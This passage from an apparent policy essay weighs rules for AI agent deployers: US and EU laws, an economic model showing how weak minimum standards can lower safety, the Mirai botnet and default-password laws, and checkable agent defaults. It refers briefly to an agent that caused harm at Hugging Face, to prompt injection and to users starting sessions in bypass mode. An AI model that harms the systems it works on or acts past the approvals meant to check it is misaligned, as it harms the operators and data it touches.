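| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with the fullest duties for the largest | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
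| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies that agreed to its first deadlines | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026 (voluntary) |

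These measures apply to OpenAI, the deployer in the Hugging Face attack, but not to PocketOS, the online shop or someone who runs OpenClaw at home. California's law also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm at Hugging Face was far smaller, so a company could comply fully with the law's catastrophic-risk rules while its agents caused similar harm.

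The European Union's AI Act places duties on deployers, but mainly on those who use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement. These deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

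Even then, an ordinary coding agent will not usually count as high-risk, because the Act classifies systems by purpose, not permissions. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can only read CVs. Access to every customer database would not make an agent high-risk if its job is to fix invoices. The Act's definition of a deployer also does not include people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so it misses many of those with the loosest settings.

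### How a weak standard can lower safety

A minimum standard for every deployer, the obvious remedy, could make AI less safe if it is weak and covers only companies downstream of the model's developer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

Their model has two companies. A developer creates a general-purpose AI, and a specialist adapts it for a particular market, for example by building a tool for writing clinical notes. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either company walks away, there is no product. Otherwise they share the revenue.

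In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety s, because customers pay more for a safer product. Let g be the level the developer reaches. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

Developer: s/2 − g²

Specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

Because of the squares, each further bit of safety costs a company more than the last. With no rule, each company adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5.

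Now suppose the law requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.4. This rule lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer can now contribute nothing to safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the whole 0.4 to sell the product at all. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.20, while the specialist's falls from 0.19 to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market.

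The table gives the results of several rules, calculated from the same formulas.

| Minimum level required | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 from the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
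| 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. A minimum above 0.5 raises it, but the specialist then earns nothing, and above 2 there is no product. A minimum can still lower safety when Laufer and colleagues let the companies negotiate their shares after hearing the rule. In their example, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

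Rules for both companies give the best result because each company gains from the other's work. Both would earn more if they both did more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking a promise to do more. The developer expects this, so it does less too. A legal minimum makes the promise credible, so both companies might prefer to be regulated.

### Does the model fit AI agents?

The result assumes that the developer can foresee how the specialist will respond, and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum. The proofs also assume that costs rise with the square of effort and that both companies would invest in safety without a rule. This last assumption is needed because a product with no safety to begin with cannot become less safe.

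The most important assumption for agents is that one company's safety work can replace the other's, which is partly true. A developer can train a model to resist prompt injection, or a deployer can limit what an injected instruction could do. But training cannot narrow a credential. A law requiring narrow credentials would therefore not let a developer save money by leaving that work to deployers, because the developer never did it. The developer might spend less on resistance to prompt injection, but only if it expected the law to make up for the loss. If it sold worldwide, making its model easier to attack would also lose it customers not covered by the law. The theoretical model includes only one developer, so it leaves out competitors that those customers could choose.

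Even so, the result is a warning to anyone who wants to raise the precautions of the least careful deployers. A minimum low enough for most deployers to meet is below what careful deployers already do, and the model predicts harm from minimums in that range. In one illustration, Laufer and colleagues apply the same minimum to three specialists. Safety falls in two of the three markets, and total safety falls too. Adding a minimum for the developer avoids this while still improving the least safe product.

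Britain has preferred to regulate AI downstream, where people use it. In November 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan said that most AI, including agents, should be regulated this way, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Judging by the model, this approach is safe only if the downstream rules are demanding or developers face rules too. Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that asking which single company is best placed to prevent harm is the wrong question, because a rule for one company changes what the others do.

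### Default passwords and the Mirai attacks

Home devices provide a test of another kind of minimum standard, which regulates the supplier's default settings. In 2016, many internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers came with the same factory password on every unit, and few owners changed it. The Mirai software searched the internet for such devices and tried combinations from a list of 62 common usernames and passwords. Each device it captured helped to search for more.

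*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. On 21 October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. Most owners of the infected devices probably never noticed. Almost all the harm fell on other people, so neither the owners nor the manufacturers had much reason to prevent it.

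California's SB 327, which took effect in January 2020, requires connected devices to have reasonable security. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this requirement if each unit has its own password, or if the user has to create a new one before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law. Britain's rules, which took effect on 29 April 2024, require each product to have a unique password or let the user set one. Unique passwords must not be easy to guess, for example by counting up from one unit to the next. Manufacturers must also say how to report security flaws and how long they will provide updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Importers and shops also have duties, so a foreign manufacturer cannot easily avoid the rules.

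No one has a good measurement of how much either law reduced attacks. Old devices remain in use for years, and each law covers only devices sold in its own jurisdiction. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had about 40% of Mirai's early infections, and a Californian law would have protected Dyn from those devices only if manufacturers had changed their products worldwide.

Attackers also had other ways into devices. Mirai's peak of about 600,000 infections came in November 2016, after a new version began to exploit a software flaw in routers, which no password rule would have fixed. Mirai's attack on the journalist Brian Krebs in 2016 reached about 0.6 terabits per second. In October 2025 Microsoft blocked an attack of 15.7 terabits per second from Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai with more than 500,000 devices. The bans did not end such attacks, but the growth of the attacks does not prove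 that the bans failed, because there would probably be even more vulnerable devices without them.

### Agent defaults that a law could cover

The password rule is practical because an inspector can check it by opening the box, the manufacturer can comply cheaply, and almost no customer wants the forbidden setting. Several agent defaults from earlier sections nearly meet the same three conditions.

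| Default | Possible minimum | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without approval | A new installation isolates commands or checks them until the user decides otherwise | Install it and ask the agent to run a command |
| Amazon's starter toolkit gave an agent access to the whole account | An automatically created role covers only that agent's own resources | Read the role |
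| Railway's API deleted data immediately | Customers can recover deleted data for a fixed period | Delete a test volume and try to restore it |
| Some agents have keys that never expire | New keys expire unless the customer chooses otherwise | Create a key and read its expiry date |

Railway has already changed its default, which suggests the change was manageable. The first rule would be harder to accept, since some people choose OpenClaw because it acts without asking.

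California's second option may suit agents better than a fixed default. The software could explain the risks of each choice and refuse to start until the user had chosen what the agent may access. Users would then have to decide, as IMDA wants, at the point when many OpenClaw users already seem to do so. They could still choose badly, just as a camera owner who has to set a password can choose "123456", which was on Mirai's list. Likewise, the quarter of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode did so despite a stricter default.

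### Self-hosted software, foreign suppliers and changing practice

Self-hosted software is the hardest case for such rules because a program on GitHub goes straight from its author to the user, without the importer and shop that a camera passes through. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, is the closest existing law to a ban on unsafe agent defaults. It requires most software sold in the EU to have a secure default configuration. But, like the product liability directive, it exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it might not cover the OpenClaw project itself.

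The law could reach foreign suppliers that sell through app stores, cloud platforms or local resellers, because a regulator can make those intermediaries responsible. A regulator has little power over a developer abroad who offers a free download. Rules in one large market can still change products everywhere if suppliers don't want to maintain two versions. This is more likely for a default than for an expensive feature, because changing a default costs the supplier little.

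The third objection is that a law can freeze a practice that is still changing. Suppose that in early 2026 a legislature had required coding agents to ask a person before every shell command. Claude Code already did nearly that by default. The law would have prohibited the change Anthropic made in August, when it replaced that default with a classifier that, in the company's own experiment, stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

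A regulator could avoid this by setting a required result, such as a maximum share of dangerous commands that may get through, and letting suppliers choose the method. But somebody would have to choose the test, and the choice could affect who passes. Claude Code's classifier did well on clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but an earlier version did badly on vague requests in the study by Ji and colleagues. Rules about expiry dates, the scope of a role and the recovery of deleted data avoid this problem because an inspector can check compliance without judging how well a model performs.
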